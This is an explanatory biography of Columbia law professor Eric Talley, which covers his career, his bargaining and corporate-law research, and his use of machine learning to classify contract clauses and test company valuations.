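# Eric Talley: his career in law and economics and his path to machine learning and AI

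## Training, faculty posts and offices

Eric Talley is an economist and corporate law scholar who holds the Marc and Eva Stern chair in law and business at Columbia Law School in New York. He writes about the duties of directors and officers, mergers, contracts and corporate finance. He previously taught at the University of Southern California (USC) and the University of California, Berkeley. His field is law and economics, the study of legal rules through the incentives they create, using economic models and data. Much of his later work is also in empirical legal studies, research that tests claims about law with systematic data such as court records, contracts or company filings.

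Corporate law relies on documents such as charters, merger agreements and securities filings, and there are far too many for one scholar to read. Talley began using machine learning to address that problem around 2008. He has since taught machine learning to law students and written about liability for self-driving cars and how data analysis will affect legal practice.

The basic tool is the classifier, a program that learns from examples how to sort items, such as contract clauses, into categories. The examples are called labelled data, because people have already sorted them by hand. Suppose a researcher wants to count the companies that have loosened the fiduciary duty of loyalty, which legally requires directors and officers to put the company's interests before their own. Someone who knows corporate law marks the provisions in a sample that loosen the duty, and the classifier learns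 from those marks how to sort the rest. If the marks are wrong, the count will be wrong too. Talley told Adam Bryla, a Columbia law student, in *Interview with Columbia Law Professor Eric Talley* that labelling by hand takes "really good, old-school lawyering."

### Los Alamos, San Diego and Stanford

Talley traces his interest in quantitative methods to his upbringing in Los Alamos, New Mexico, where his neighbours were families of mathematicians and physicists. He attended the University of California, San Diego, from 1984 to 1988. His curriculum vitae (Talley, 2026) lists majors in economics and political science and a minor in mathematics.

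He began graduate work at Stanford in 1989 and started law school in 1991, in a joint program leading to a J.D. and a Ph.D. in economics. He told Bryla that he wanted to be in law but also wanted to use his quantitative skills. The economics side included numerical methods and some early work on neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the connections between many simple units. Talley says he first saw a link between this material and law there, though few people in the 1990s advertised one.

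Paul Milgrom, who shared the 2020 Nobel prize in economics for his work on auctions, chaired Talley's dissertation committee. The other members were Ian Ayres and A. Mitchell Polinsky, both economists who work on law. Talley wrote about bargaining under incomplete information and finished the dissertation in 1999, when he was already an associate professor of law.

In 1990 and again in 1992, while still a graduate student, Talley gave seminars to Stanford's law faculty on economic analysis and game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose. He was an articles editor of the *Stanford Law Review* in 1993–94. The only law-firm work he lists was at Brown & Bain in Palo Alto, where he spent the summer of 1993 and then worked briefly as a contract specialist, a role he describes as non-practicing consultancy.

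### Southern California, RAND and Berkeley

USC hired Talley as an assistant professor of law in 1995 and made him a full professor in 2000. In 2005–06 he held the Ivadelle and Theodore Johnson chair in law and business and a second appointment in finance and business economics at USC's business school.

From 2002 to 2004 Talley directed two research centers. The university set up the first, the USC Center in Law, Economics and Organization, with an $800,000 seed grant that he helped lead. The second was a joint venture with the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) to study law and rational choice, which models people as consistently pursuing their own goals. The John Olin Foundation, which had given Talley fellowships as a student, funded it with $300,000, and he was the principal investigator. He also held a visiting post at Caltech from 2001 to 2003. He taught courses there in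 law and economics and in the regulation of securities markets, according to an earlier version of his CV (Talley, 2023).

From 2004 to 2015, alongside his professorships, Talley was an adjunct senior economist in the Institute for Civil Justice at RAND, a nonprofit research organization in Santa Monica. His work there was commissioned policy research. He helped lead a $1.5 million grant from the Kauffman Foundation that paid for a RAND center on how regulation and litigation affect small businesses. In 2007 and 2008 he directed a task in a study of investment advisers and broker-dealers for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). He was also part of a large team that worked on the design of a national research fund for Qatar.

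Talley's profile at the Columbia Data Science Institute lists his RAND post as ending in 2013 and his Johnson chair as starting in 2004. His own CVs from 2023, 2025 and 2026 give 2015 and 2005 instead, and are probably more reliable.

Talley was a visiting professor at Berkeley in 2005–06, while still holding his chair at USC. His current faculty page, Columbia Law School's *Eric Talley*, lists only the tenured Berkeley appointment, which began in 2006. In 2009 Berkeley gave him the Rosalinde and Arthur Gilbert Foundation chair in law, business and the economy, which he kept until he left.

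He co-directed the Berkeley Center for Law, Business and the Economy, the law school's hub for business law, from his visiting year until 2014. From 2011 he also sat on the campus Budget Committee, which reviews faculty appointments and promotions, and he chaired it in 2013–14. He was a visitor at Harvard in 2008–09 and at Chicago in 2011. Between those visits, he and Johan Walden wrote an appraisal of the government's 2009 stress tests of large banks for the congressional panel, chaired by Elizabeth Warren, that oversaw the bank rescue.

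### Columbia, two chairs and the Millstein Center

Talley joined Columbia on July 1, 2015, as the Isidor and Seville Sulzbacher Professor of Law. Columbia Law School's announcement, *Distinguished Corporate Law Expert and Economist Eric L. Talley to Join Columbia* (2015), described him as an authority on corporate law, corporate finance, contracts, and law and economics. It did not mention machine learning, although he had already published on it.

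He held the Sulzbacher chair for ten years. Talley (2025) still listed it as his current title in a CV dated March 2025, so he moved to the Stern chair later that year. Ronald Gilson, a corporate law scholar of an older generation, is the Stern chair's emeritus professor (Columbia Law School, *Professor Ronald Gilson*). Columbia Law School listed Kimberlé Crenshaw as the Sulzbacher professor in May 2026.

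Talley has changed chairs, but many biographies still give his earlier Sulzbacher title, including the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Eric Leonard Talley* and the International Center for Law & Economics' *Eric Talley*. An article of his printed in August 2026 also gives the old title.

Since 2017 he has also co-directed the law school's Millstein Center for Global Markets and Corporate Ownership. Ira Millstein, a senior partner at the law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges, founded it in 2012 to support research on how companies finance and govern themselves over the long term, according to Columbia Law School. Talley directs the center's research and programs, and some of this work is closer to advice than scholarship. In a center statement on the appointment of a new executive director, he spoke of helping companies and boards with stakeholder governance, which means considering employees,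 customers and others as well as shareholders when running a company.

The center and the law school also produce the podcast he hosts, *Beyond "Unprecedented": The Post-Pandemic Economy*, which had run for three seasons by 2024. Earlier, in 2006, he had a weekly slot on *Marketplace*, the public radio program on business.

### Empirical legal studies and data science

Talley's office in the Society for Empirical Legal Studies is probably the one outside his own law schools that matters most for his turn to machine learning. Scholars launched the society in 2004 to encourage research that checks legal theories against data. Kathryn Zeiler, a former student of his who is now a law professor at Boston University, explained the need for it in the university's *Professor Kathryn Zeiler Named to Society for Empirical Legal Studies Leadership*. For decades, she said, legal scholars had imported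 theories from economics, psychology and sociology while "working on blind faith." Better data let them test the theories before building policy on them.

Talley sat on the society's board from 2009 to 2022. He was co-president in 2013–14, and Berkeley hosted the annual conference in 2014. He later chaired the board until Zeiler succeeded him in 2019. Talley lists a second term as co-president for 2026–27.

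The field he came back to lead has changed a good deal in the meantime. Northwestern Pritzker School of Law's *Conference on Empirical Legal Studies (CELS 2026)* lists a keynote by Elliott Ash at the society's October meeting on unlocking legal texts with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. It also lists a workshop the day before on using Claude Code, an AI coding tool, to link and clean datasets and run analyses, with instruction on verifying the output at each stage.

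Talley served on the executive committee of Columbia's Data Science Institute from 2015 to 2026. The institute also lists him as an affiliate in cybersecurity and a member of its computational social science committee. The European Corporate Governance Institute made him a research member in 2022, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, an honorary society that also runs policy research, elected him in 2024.

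### Teaching and former students

Columbia's graduating classes of 2017 and 2022 gave Talley the Willis L. M. Reese Prize for Excellence in Teaching. One of his teaching methods is to act out textbook problems. In a hypothetical long used in American contracts courses, a man promises to pay someone for walking across the Brooklyn Bridge, then revokes the promise when the walker is halfway across. Columbia Law School's *Eric Talley Elected to American Academy of Arts and Sciences* (2024) recounts that in 2021 Talley walked his class across the bridge and held the discussion outside the federal courthouse on the Manhattan side.

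Talley's course list included "Machine Learning and Law" in 2023 and still did in March 2025, but by July 2026 it had "Law and Artificial Intelligence" instead. The new name is broader, since machine learning is one family of techniques within AI, and a course on law and AI can cover regulation of the technology as well as its use by lawyers. Columbia Law School's *Legal Methods II* page, which is recent enough to give Talley the Stern title, still describes a one-week immersive course called "Machine Learning and Law", on applying these tools to legal practice and research. The faculty page lists "Law and AI" as an area in which he does research and teaches both semester-long and immersive courses. He therefore seems to have added to the older course rather than dropped it.

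Several people who trained with him became his co-authors, and they turn up throughout his work with data:

- Julian Nyarko was a postdoctoral fellow at Columbia from 2019 to 2021 and is now a professor at Stanford Law School. He and Talley have written together on constitutional argument, on how merger contracts evolve, and on a new collection of merger agreements.
- Jens Frankenreiter, a postdoctoral fellow in 2018–19, now holds a chair at Washington University in St. Louis. His papers with Talley include *Cleaning Corporate Governance* (2021) and *Sticky Charters?* (2026).
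- Sarath Sanga took his economics doctorate at Berkeley and teaches at Yale Law School. He and Talley published a 2024 article on fiduciary duties in startups backed by venture capital.
- Reilly Steel was a Columbia law student and a fellow of the Millstein Center in 2017–18. He is now an associate professor at Columbia, and has a working paper with Talley on merger contracts and regulatory risk.

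### Work as an expert witness

Since 2016 Talley has been an affiliated expert of Cornerstone Research, a consulting firm that supplies expert witnesses and economic analysis for lawsuits. According to Cornerstone Research's *Eric L. Talley*, he consults and testifies on breach of contract, mergers, insider trading and claims that insiders took business opportunities belonging to their company. He also estimates damages. He has testified in American federal, state and bankruptcy courts, in arbitrations, and in the Chancery Division of the High Court in London.

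Talley spoke by invitation at the annual retreat of Delaware's judges in 2018, 2020 and 2024. Delaware law governs many of the largest American companies.

Talley's Cornerstone affiliation is relevant to his academic career because some of his scholarship concerns the kind of expert work he does himself. *Validating Valuation*, an article with Andrew Baker and Jonah Gelbach due out in 2026, is about using statistical learning to limit the discretion of experts who tell courts what a company is worth. Talley has firsthand knowledge of that discretion and a professional interest in how courts treat expert evidence, though the proposal to limit it is unflattering to the profession.

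## Research on bargaining, corporate duties and contracts

Much of Talley's research is about bargaining under incomplete information, which was also the subject of his dissertation. Negotiators usually know something the other side does not, such as how badly they want the deal. Economists call this private information. Legal rules affect whether people reveal it, hide it or lie about it.

### Splitting ownership to encourage trade

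Suppose an owner values a plot of land at $60 and a buyer values it at $80. Any price in between would leave both better off. But the owner has a reason to overstate what the land is worth to her, and the buyer has a reason to understate what it is worth to him. If both exaggerate too much, they will conclude that no deal is possible, and the land will stay with the owner, who values it less.

This is a problem for the Coase theorem, which holds that if bargaining has no costs, a legal right will end up with whoever values it most, no matter who had it first. Many scholars thought that when bargaining costs were low but not zero, the law should make ownership clear and absolute. Anyone who wanted the property would then have to negotiate with its owner.

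In 1995 Talley and Ian Ayres of Yale Law School challenged that advice in *Solomonic Bargaining*. They argued that when private information is the main obstacle, people may trade more easily if each owns part of the property. The title refers to the biblical King Solomon, who offered to cut a disputed baby in two and learned from the women's reactions which of them was the mother.

A sole owner can only sell, so she has a reason to overstate what the asset is worth to her. A part-owner does not yet know whether he will sell his share or buy the other one. If he names a high figure, he may have to buy at a high price, and if he names a low one, he may have to sell at a low price. Ayres and Talley call this uncertainty an "identity crisis," and it weakens the motive to lie in either direction. Business partners already use the idea in a common type of buy-sell agreement, where the partner who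 wants to split up names a price and the other decides whether to buy or sell at it.

In an invented example, two people each own half of a plot. The first values the whole at $40 and the second values it at $80. Each bids a value for the whole plot, the higher bidder buys the other's half, and the price is half the average of the two bids. If both bid truthfully, the average is $60 and the second owner pays $30. The first owner receives $30 for a half worth $20 to him, and the second pays $30 for a half worth $40 to her, so each gains $10.

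The example assumes truthful bids, but real bidders would still misstate their values a little. In Ayres and Talley's model, each side knows only that the other's value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. Someone with a low value expects to sell and overstates it slightly, while someone with a high value expects to buy and understates it. Under their equations, the $40 owner would bid about $43 and the $80 owner would bid $70. The price would fall to about $28, but the land would still go to the person who values it more.

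Sole ownership does worse in the same model. The parties trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the owner's by at least $25, so the owner at $60 and the buyer at $80 would not trade. On average, whoever ends up with the land values it at $64.06, compared with $66.67 under equal shares, which is the most any rule could achieve. Without any trade the average would be $50, so sole ownership still captures about 84% of the possible gains.

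An uncertain lawsuit can have the same effect as shared ownership. If a factory and its neighbor each have an even chance of winning the right to control pollution, each in effect owns half of that right, and neither knows whether it will end up buying or selling. Vague law may therefore help people to settle, which is awkward for anyone who thinks courts should always try to be predictable. But keeping the law vague may not be practical, since each new precedent tends to make the next case easier to predict.

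Ayres and Talley acknowledged limits to their argument. Equal shares produce a perfect result only in a very stylized game in which both sides submit their bids at once. Shared ownership also gives each owner less reason to improve the property, because the other may capture part of the benefit. If the law gives a share to someone who would never have been the best owner, that person can hold out for a high price. When both sides are estimating the same unknown value, as often happens in litigation, an honest bid may reveal information that leads the other side to ask for more.

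### The dispute over liability rules

Ayres and Talley also treated damages as a way of dividing ownership. Under a property rule, nobody may take property without the owner's consent. Under a liability rule, someone else may take it and pay damages set by a court, so that person in effect holds an option to buy it.

Suppose the damages are $50. An owner who values the property at $90 might pay the other side not to take it, while an owner who values it at $10 would gladly sell, even for less than $50. The other side can therefore tell from the kind of offer whether the owner's value is above or below $50. Under a property rule, owners only offer to sell, so the other side learns much less from their offers.

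One of their real examples comes from early radio. The Marconi company held patents on a basic component, and AT&T had a license to a major improvement that relied on it. After a court confirmed that Marconi could block the improvement, the two companies went nearly ten years without reaching an agreement. Ayres and Talley suggested that in cases like this, a right to use the older patent for a set fee might produce a deal sooner.

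They also found that courts can do harm by measuring damages too carefully. If damages always equal the owner's actual loss, she has no reason to pay anyone to leave her property alone. In their model, half of negotiations then end with one side taking the property, compared with 35% when damages are fixed at $50.

The law and economics scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell objected to the claim about liability rules in *Do Liability Rules Facilitate Bargaining?* (1995). They accepted that these rules can lead to better outcomes but doubted that bargaining was the reason. A liability rule does some good even when nobody negotiates, because a person who values the property at more than the damages will take it and pay. If bargaining works perfectly, both kinds of rule lead to equally good outcomes, so bargaining must improve outcomes more under property rules, which do worse without it.

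Kaplow and Shavell illustrated the point with an example. Without bargaining, the parties' total welfare is $90 under a liability rule and $70 under a property rule, and perfect bargaining would raise both to $100. If the parties make half of the worthwhile deals, bargaining adds $5 under the liability rule and $15 under the property rule. Kaplow and Shavell called their general conjecture "only a guess," but said that Ayres and Talley's own example supported it.

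They were right about the example. In it, bargaining raises the expected value from $50 to $59.75 under the property rule and from $55 to $59.88 under the liability rule. The final expected value is 13 cents higher under the liability rule, but bargaining adds only half as much under that rule.

Ayres and Talley replied in the same volume of the *Yale Law Journal*. In *Distinguishing Between Consensual and Nonconsensual Advantages of Liability Rules*, they conceded that their example had not separated the benefits of bargaining from the benefits of taking and paying, and offered a new one meant to do so. They also described their original claim as a "possibility theorem" that liability rules might help people trade, which was enough to refute the view that property rules must be better whenever bargaining is easy. The first article gives the impression of a much stronger claim. The dispute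 was only about liability rules, however, and did not affect the argument for half-ownership.

Later theory partly supports both sides. In *Property Rights and the Efficiency of Bargaining*, Segal and Whinston (2016) found that when bargaining is imperfect, the best level of damages is often close to the victim's expected harm, which is also the best level when nobody can bargain. A court could therefore often start from the same number in both cases. However, they also found that a liability rule that only slightly weakens a simple property right does worse than the property right itself.

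### Managers and corporate opportunities

In the late 1990s Talley turned to corporate law, where managers often have information their companies lack. His article "Turning Servile Opportunities to Gold" (1998) is a strategic analysis of the corporate opportunity doctrine, the part of the duty of loyalty that bars insiders from taking business prospects that belong to the company. Talley notes that *Corporate Practice Commentator* named it one of the ten best corporate and securities articles of 1999.

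The classic case is *Guth v. Loft*, which the Delaware Supreme Court decided in 1939. Charles Guth was the president of Loft, a company that made candy and ran soda fountains. He acquired an interest in the Pepsi-Cola business for himself and used Loft's money and facilities to build it up. The court held that the opportunity had belonged to Loft and that Guth had to hand over his shares.

Most cases are harder, because the board may never hear about the prospect. The manager who finds it has a better idea than the board of what it is worth, and knows whether he came across it through his job. If the law gives every such prospect to the company, he may keep quiet about what he finds or stop looking for new business. If the law is too lenient, he can keep the best prospects and give the company the rest.

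Requiring a manager to offer the prospect to the company first only partly solves this problem. The board may have to rely on his account of the prospect's value when deciding whether to pursue it. If he wants it for himself, he has the same reason to understate its value as any buyer in *Solomonic Bargaining*. The investment problem that Ayres and Talley saw in shared ownership also arises under the doctrine, since a manager who expects to lose what he finds has less reason to search.

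Talley returned to the corporate opportunity doctrine in 2001, when he and Mira Hashmall wrote about it for company lawyers. In 2015 he commented on *AngioScore v. TriReme*, a case about the conflict between fiduciary duties and entrepreneurial innovation. He and Gabriel Rauterberg then studied corporate opportunity waivers, in which companies give up in advance their claim to some business opportunities.

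### How merger contracts change

In November 2019 the French luxury group LVMH agreed to buy the jeweler Tiffany for $16.2 billion. The coronavirus pandemic arrived before the deal closed, and both companies had to shut many of their stores. LVMH then tried to back out of the deal under the agreement's "material adverse change" (MAC) clause, which lets a buyer withdraw if the target's condition worsens enough.

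The clause listed several kinds of event that did not count, including natural and political disasters, but did not mention public health crises. Tiffany argued that the exceptions covered the pandemic anyway. LVMH replied that such a specific list made the omission look deliberate. The companies settled in late 2020 and cut the price by roughly half a billion dollars.

In *Contractual Evolution* (2022), Jennejohn, Nyarko and Talley used this dispute to introduce the question of how such terms change over time. Lawyers often write the terms with little help, since the executives and bankers have usually agreed on the price and left the negotiations by the time the details are worked out. Who bears a very large risk can therefore depend on what the lawyers happen to know.

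Scholars had disagreed about how well this process works. Some thought contract terms respond to market pressure much as prices do. Others thought lawyers copy old language almost unchanged, or that they rewrite it needlessly, perhaps to bill more hours. Talley had already documented one case of rapid change, in which lenders and borrowers began adding "Revlon blocker" provisions to their contracts after a federal court let Revlon's lenders keep money that Citibank had sent them by mistake.

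Jennejohn and colleagues tried to fit these patterns into one theory by modeling bargaining over a series of similar deals. In their model, lawyers start with a general belief about the market, receive an imperfect signal about each deal, and draw on what they learned from earlier ones. Whether a new term spreads depends on how efficient it is and on whether the lawyers can tell that it is efficient.

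Even when a new clause would help most buyers, a lawyer who strongly believes the old wording is adequate may ignore one warning and change her mind only after several deals. If the signals are inaccurate, she may learn the wrong lesson and carry a bad clause from one client to the next. The authors ran simulations that varied the strength of the starting belief, the accuracy of the signal and the number of law firms. They found that terms could evolve in undesirable as well as desirable directions.

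They then turned to more than 2,000 merger agreements from the previous two decades and tracked when several kinds of clause appeared:

- exceptions for pandemics in MAC clauses
- conditions about the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases for national security risks
- reverse termination fees, which a buyer pays if it fails to complete the deal
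- "#MeToo" provisions, in which the target typically gives assurances about sexual harassment allegations

The clauses spread in different ways, and the authors concluded that no single account of contractual change fits every case. Efficiency, information and learning mattered to different degrees in different settings. This result is sensible and counts against the view that contract language never changes. But a theory that allows for change that is fast or slow, good or bad, is hard to prove wrong. The theory would be more useful if researchers could measure what lawyers knew about a clause beforehand and use that to predict how quickly it would spread.

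Talley has continued to work on both the data and the theory. He helped publish a collection of merger agreements from 2000 to 2020. In a 2026 working paper, he, Jennejohn, Joshua Higbee and Cree Jones examine why the parties settle the price and the other terms in the order they do.

### Opting out of public corporate law

Merger lawyers write contracts under corporate law that a state supplies. Talley has asked more than once whether private parties could also supply it. In *On Public Versus Private Provision of Corporate Law* (2006), Hadfield and Talley treated law partly as a service that makes companies and transactions more valuable. They compared competition between states with competition between private providers, using a framework drawn from spatial models in economics, in which sellers choose where to position themselves among customers who want different things.

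He returned to the subject with Dorothy Lund, his Columbia colleague and co-director of the Millstein Center. *Should Corporate Law Go Private?* (Lund and Talley, 2025) proposes that companies remain incorporated in Delaware but rely much more on private agreements. Shareholders would set governance terms by contract and send disputes to a private decision-maker instead of a court. Recent changes to Delaware law already allow much of this, and the paper offers a template for doing it.

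Their argument starts from a long debate about why states compete for incorporations. One camp thinks states attract companies by favoring managers at the expense of shareholders, and the other thinks they do so by offering rules that make companies more valuable. Lund and Talley object that both camps expect competition to produce one standard kind of corporate law. Because companies have very different needs and states have their own budgets and politics, Lund and Talley expect states to offer different products, as firms do in many other markets.

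Delaware has long led the market for corporate law. In a shorter version of their argument in *Regulation* magazine, Lund and Talley list the usual explanations: expert judges, extensive precedent, a specialized bar, a flexible statute and a legislature that traditionally treated corporate law as a technical matter. They think the legislature no longer treats it that way, and their main evidence is Senate Bill 21, which Delaware enacted in 2025.

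A team at the law firm Richards, Layton & Finger drafted the bill over Valentine's Day weekend. The firm was then representing Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg in lawsuits over fiduciary duties. The draft narrowed the duty of loyalty and shareholders' rights to inspect company records, and its sponsors bypassed the state bar committee that normally reviews such proposals. Lawmakers soon added a provision that applied the new rules to past conduct if nobody had yet sued over it. The day after the bill became public, Talley, Rauterberg and Sarath Sanga published a warning that called the bill the largest one-year revision of Delaware's corporate code since at least 1967.

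Supporters of the bill said Delaware had to act before more companies left. A Delaware judge had struck down Musk's $56 billion pay package at Tesla in 2024, and Musk had told his followers never to incorporate in the state. Lund and Talley think the evidence of an exodus was thin. They also cite research indicating that the bill did not improve Delaware's competitive position, as one would expect if interest groups had shaped it for their own purposes.

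The proposed solution is to use private agreements. A company's investors probably know more than legislators about what it needs, and they can write terms to suit it. A contract also gives them some protection if the legislature changes the default rules again.

However, it does not protect them completely. Companies can opt out of the courts only because Delaware's statutes let them, and the state's legislature could withdraw or narrow that permission. With Senate Bill 21, the legislature acted quickly and changed the rules for conduct that had already taken place.

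Private decisions may also add little to the precedent that makes Delaware attractive. If many companies opted out, the courts would decide fewer cases and give the remaining companies less guidance. Shareholders in a large public company seldom negotiate governance terms one by one, so a founder or controlling shareholder could propose an agreement that suits insiders and leave everyone else to accept it or sell their shares.

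The *Journal of Corporation Law* is due to publish the article in 2026 as the centerpiece of a small symposium, which should include published responses from other scholars.

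## Machine learning as a tool for reading contracts and valuing companies

Talley told Bryla that around 2008 he began applying his quantitative training from Los Alamos and Stanford to legal research. During the financial crisis many companies tried to get out of contracts by invoking "act of God" clauses, which excuse a party when something extraordinary happens, and he wanted to see what became of those contracts. He read books on linguistics by computer scientists, worked with a programmer and learned some Python.

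MAC clauses serve a similar purpose in merger agreements, and Talley's 2009 article on them, *On Uncertainty, Ambiguity, and Contractual Conditions*, probably grew out of the same project. In it, he distinguished risk, where people know the odds, from uncertainty, where nobody can reliably estimate them. He argued that MAC clauses can settle who bears the uncertainty in a merger, and he checked the argument against data on real clauses.

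### Reading merger clauses by computer

Testing claims about contracts usually means paying people to read the contracts and record what each clause covers. In *The Measure of a MAC*, Talley and O'Kane (2012) tried to automate part of that work. Their labelled data came from a well-known set of hand-coded merger agreement clauses.

One of their methods used regular expressions, search patterns more flexible than a plain word search. A pattern might flag any clause where "war" or "terrorism" appears within ten words of "except." Anyone can check what the pattern does, but it will miss a clause that uses "hostilities" instead unless the researcher thought to include that word.

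They also used latent semantic analysis, which counts the words in each clause, finds words that tend to occur together, and places clauses with similar wording near one another. It can therefore put a clause about "hostilities" close to clauses about "war" if the rest of the language is similar. But people can find it hard to tell why the method placed two clauses together.

Talley and O'Kane found that both methods worked well and that a hybrid of the two predicted better than either alone. They then simulated a test on unseen data, and the results generally held up. The program reproduced the hand coding and also helped them correct and extend it. Talley told Bryla that the paper was probably one of the first to analyze contracts with machine learning.

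### Counting corporate opportunity waivers

Talley's next large project needed a classifier much more, because nobody knew which documents to read. In 2000 Delaware began letting companies waive the corporate opportunity doctrine in advance, and eight other states followed. A company could put the waiver in its charter, its bylaws, a contract or a board resolution. Practitioners thought few companies had adopted one.

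In *Contracting Out of the Fiduciary Duty of Loyalty* (2017), Rauterberg and Talley searched more than 21 million documents that companies had filed with the SEC between 1995 and March 2016. They looked for sentences that mentioned a business opportunity along with a word such as "waive" or "renounce," and found 10,682 candidate passages. With a small group of research assistants, they read a random sample of 1,000 and recorded up to 41 details about each, such as whom the waiver covered. About 62% of the passages disclosed a real waiver.

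These 1,000 passages were the training data for a classifier that largely followed the 2012 procedure. *A Machine Learning Classifier for Corporate Opportunity Waivers* (Rauterberg and Talley, 2016) explained how it worked, using five lines from the nursery rhyme "Hickory Dickory Dock" as an example.

The program first removes punctuation and reduces each word to its stem, so that "walked" and "walking" both become "walk." It then counts the words in each line and gives more weight to words that are rare elsewhere. A word's weight in a line is the share of its uses that fall in that line, multiplied by the natural logarithm of the ratio of total lines to lines containing the word. "Mouse" appears once in each of two of the five lines, so its weight in each is ½ × ln(5/2), or about 0.46. "Up" appears in only one line, so its weight there is ln(5), or about 1.61.

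This produces a table with eleven columns, one for each word. Singular value decomposition then compresses the table into a few scores for each line while keeping as much of the variation as possible. With two scores per line, the two identical "Hickory, dickory, dock" lines land on the same point, and the two lines about the mouse land near each other. "The clock struck one" lies far from all of them.

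For the waivers, Rauterberg and Talley kept fourteen scores per passage. They used logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, to turn the scores into a probability that the passage disclosed a waiver. The program counted any passage at 50% or above as disclosing one.

The classifier's labels matched the human readers' on 93.5% of the 1,000 passages. Answering yes every time would have been right for about 62%. To see how the classifier would do on new text, the authors trained it on roughly three-quarters of the labelled passages and tested it on the rest, then repeated this 1,000 times with different random splits. Its accuracy averaged 92.5%.

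The authors also reread the 65 passages that the program and the people had labeled differently. They judged the people's labels correct in about 80% of these cases and the program's correct in the rest. They then corrected the labels and retrained the classifier.

The program found 6,859 waiver disclosures by 1,592 companies in the full set of candidate passages. The company total is less certain than the number of disclosures, because a single false alarm can add a company to the list. At the error rate in the tests, the program would wrongly flag about 420 passages. Even if each came from a different company with no real waiver, about 1,170 companies would remain, so the conventional view that few companies used waivers was wrong.

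Many of the waivers were also very broad. Delaware's statute refers to specified opportunities or categories of opportunity, but about 36% of the waivers in the hand-coded sample covered all opportunities, and 48% covered all but a reserved category. Directors were the most common beneficiaries. Nearly half of the waivers also applied to officers, who usually work for the company full time and have less need to pursue business elsewhere.

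Directors chosen by investors have a better reason to want a waiver. The online lender Prosper Marketplace had four outside directors who between them sat on the boards of at least fourteen other companies. Without a waiver, a director who heard of a promising deal might have had to offer it to several of these companies at once. The companies could then have bid against each other, which Talley called "the worst possible outcome" in Columbia Law School's *The Ties Between Loyalty and Shareholder Value*.

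### How investors responded to the waivers

Rauterberg and Talley used an event study to see what investors thought of the waivers. This method compares a company's share price around an announcement with the price expected from movements in the wider market. In the four days around the first disclosure of a waiver, share prices rose an average of 1% to 1.5% more than expected. The increase was generally not statistically significant, so it could have been due to chance.

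Talley sounded more confident in the law school's account, where he said the market "tends to reward" companies that issue waivers. The article supports the weaker claim that investors did not clearly object. Companies with waivers also tended to be profitable and well established, but that does not prove the waivers helped. The authors noted that self-interested managers may find it easier to get a waiver at a healthy company because its shareholders are paying less attention.

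Later evidence is less favorable for large companies. In *Disloyal Managers and Shareholders' Wealth*, Fich, Harford and Tran (2023) studied public companies as nine states adopted waiver laws between 2000 and 2016. Research spending and patenting fell after the laws passed, and the most talented inventors left for startups. Accounting returns worsened at large companies but improved at small ones, whose share prices also rose when the laws passed.

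Rauterberg and Talley mainly looked at how investors reacted to a company's own waiver over a few days, which might not reflect a later decline in research. Fich and colleagues looked at what happened to companies after the law changed. Their results suggest that the laws helped the small companies that legislators had in mind but harmed some of the larger ones that were also free to use them.

Talley used the waiver classifier again in *Is the Future of Law a Driverless Car* (2018) as an example of work that computers could take over from lawyers.

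### Checking and sharing legal data

*Cleaning Corporate Governance* (2021), which Talley wrote with Jens Frankenreiter, Cathy Hwang and Yaron Nili, found many errors in data that other scholars had relied on for years. Talley and his co-authors collected three decades of charters from thousands of public companies and compared them with the G-Index, a widely used score that counts provisions restricting shareholders' rights. They found an error rate of more than 80%. Correcting the errors substantially weakened a well-known finding that companies with better governance earn higher returns for investors.

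In a 2019 study with David Pozen and Julian Nyarko, Talley used text analysis on speeches in Congress since 1873 and found that arguments about the Constitution had become more polarized over the previous four decades. He also helped publish a large collection of merger agreements from 2000 to 2020, which other researchers can use to train and test their own tools.

### Why valuation experts disagree

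Talley has also applied machine learning to valuing companies, which courts must often do in disputes over mergers, bankruptcies and taxes. Each side usually hires its own expert, and their valuations can differ widely. In a case about the computer maker Dell, two distinguished experts differed by about $28 billion.

*Validating Valuation* (Baker, Gelbach and Talley, 2026) argues that paid experts, including Talley, can produce such gaps without breaking any professional rules. The article focuses on comparable companies valuation, which estimates what a company is worth from the market values of similar companies. Real estate appraisers do much the same when they value a house from the price per square foot of nearby houses.

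Suppose a company earns $10 million a year, and the market values five similar companies at 6, 8, 9, 14 and 18 times their earnings. The median multiple of 9 gives a value of $90 million, and the mean of 11 gives $110 million. An expert who argues that only the three highest-valued companies are truly similar can use their mean and reach about $137 million. The expert also had some freedom in choosing the original five.

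Baker and colleagues point out that this procedure is an example of k-nearest neighbors, a machine-learning method that dates from the early 1950s. To predict an unknown value, the method finds the *k* most similar cases whose values are known and averages those values. The user has to decide which characteristics matter, how to measure similarity, how many cases to use and how to combine their values. Because the result is a prediction, a researcher can test each set of choices on companies whose value is already known.

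They ran that test on public companies, whose market value is known from their share prices. They randomly drew 10,000 combinations of a company and a date from data for 2000 to 2020. They valued each company on its date in 24 ways, by combining one of two textbook lists of characteristics, one of two measures of similarity, one of three numbers of comparable companies, and either the mean or the median.

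One of the companies was Landstar System, a trucking business that the market valued at about $4.5 billion. The 24 estimates ranged from $3.8 billion to $9.7 billion. No single choice explained the spread, since each option led to both high and low figures.

The paper then compared two hypothetical experts, one for the defense who always chose the second-lowest estimate and one for the plaintiff who always chose the second-highest. Across the 10,000 cases, the defense's figure was most often about 25% below the market value and the plaintiff's about 25% above it. The typical gap between them was therefore about half the value of the company, even though both experts had followed the textbooks.

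A judge could instead take the median of all 24 estimates. This removes most of the bias, or tendency to err in one direction, but leaves a great deal of variance. About 10% of the medians were more than 40% too low, and 13% were more than 40% too high.

### Letting the data choose the comparisons

Baker and colleagues propose using penalized regression to set the weight of each comparable company. The regression estimates how the target's value has moved with the values of other companies in its industry, and uses that pattern to predict the target's value on the date in dispute.

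Ordinary regression has trouble with this task. Landstar had twelve possible peers but only eight quarters of data, so countless sets of weights would fit the past perfectly, and many of them would predict badly. Penalized regression adds a cost for large weights. It minimizes

squared prediction errors + λ × penalty on the weights,

where a larger λ makes the penalty heavier. The authors tried three versions. Lasso penalizes the absolute size of the weights and can reduce some of them to zero, which drops those companies from the comparison. Ridge penalizes the squares of the weights and usually keeps every company, while elastic net mixes the two. The program sets λ by leaving out part of the data, predicting it from the rest and choosing the value that works best. An expert therefore has fewer chances to adjust the answer by hand.

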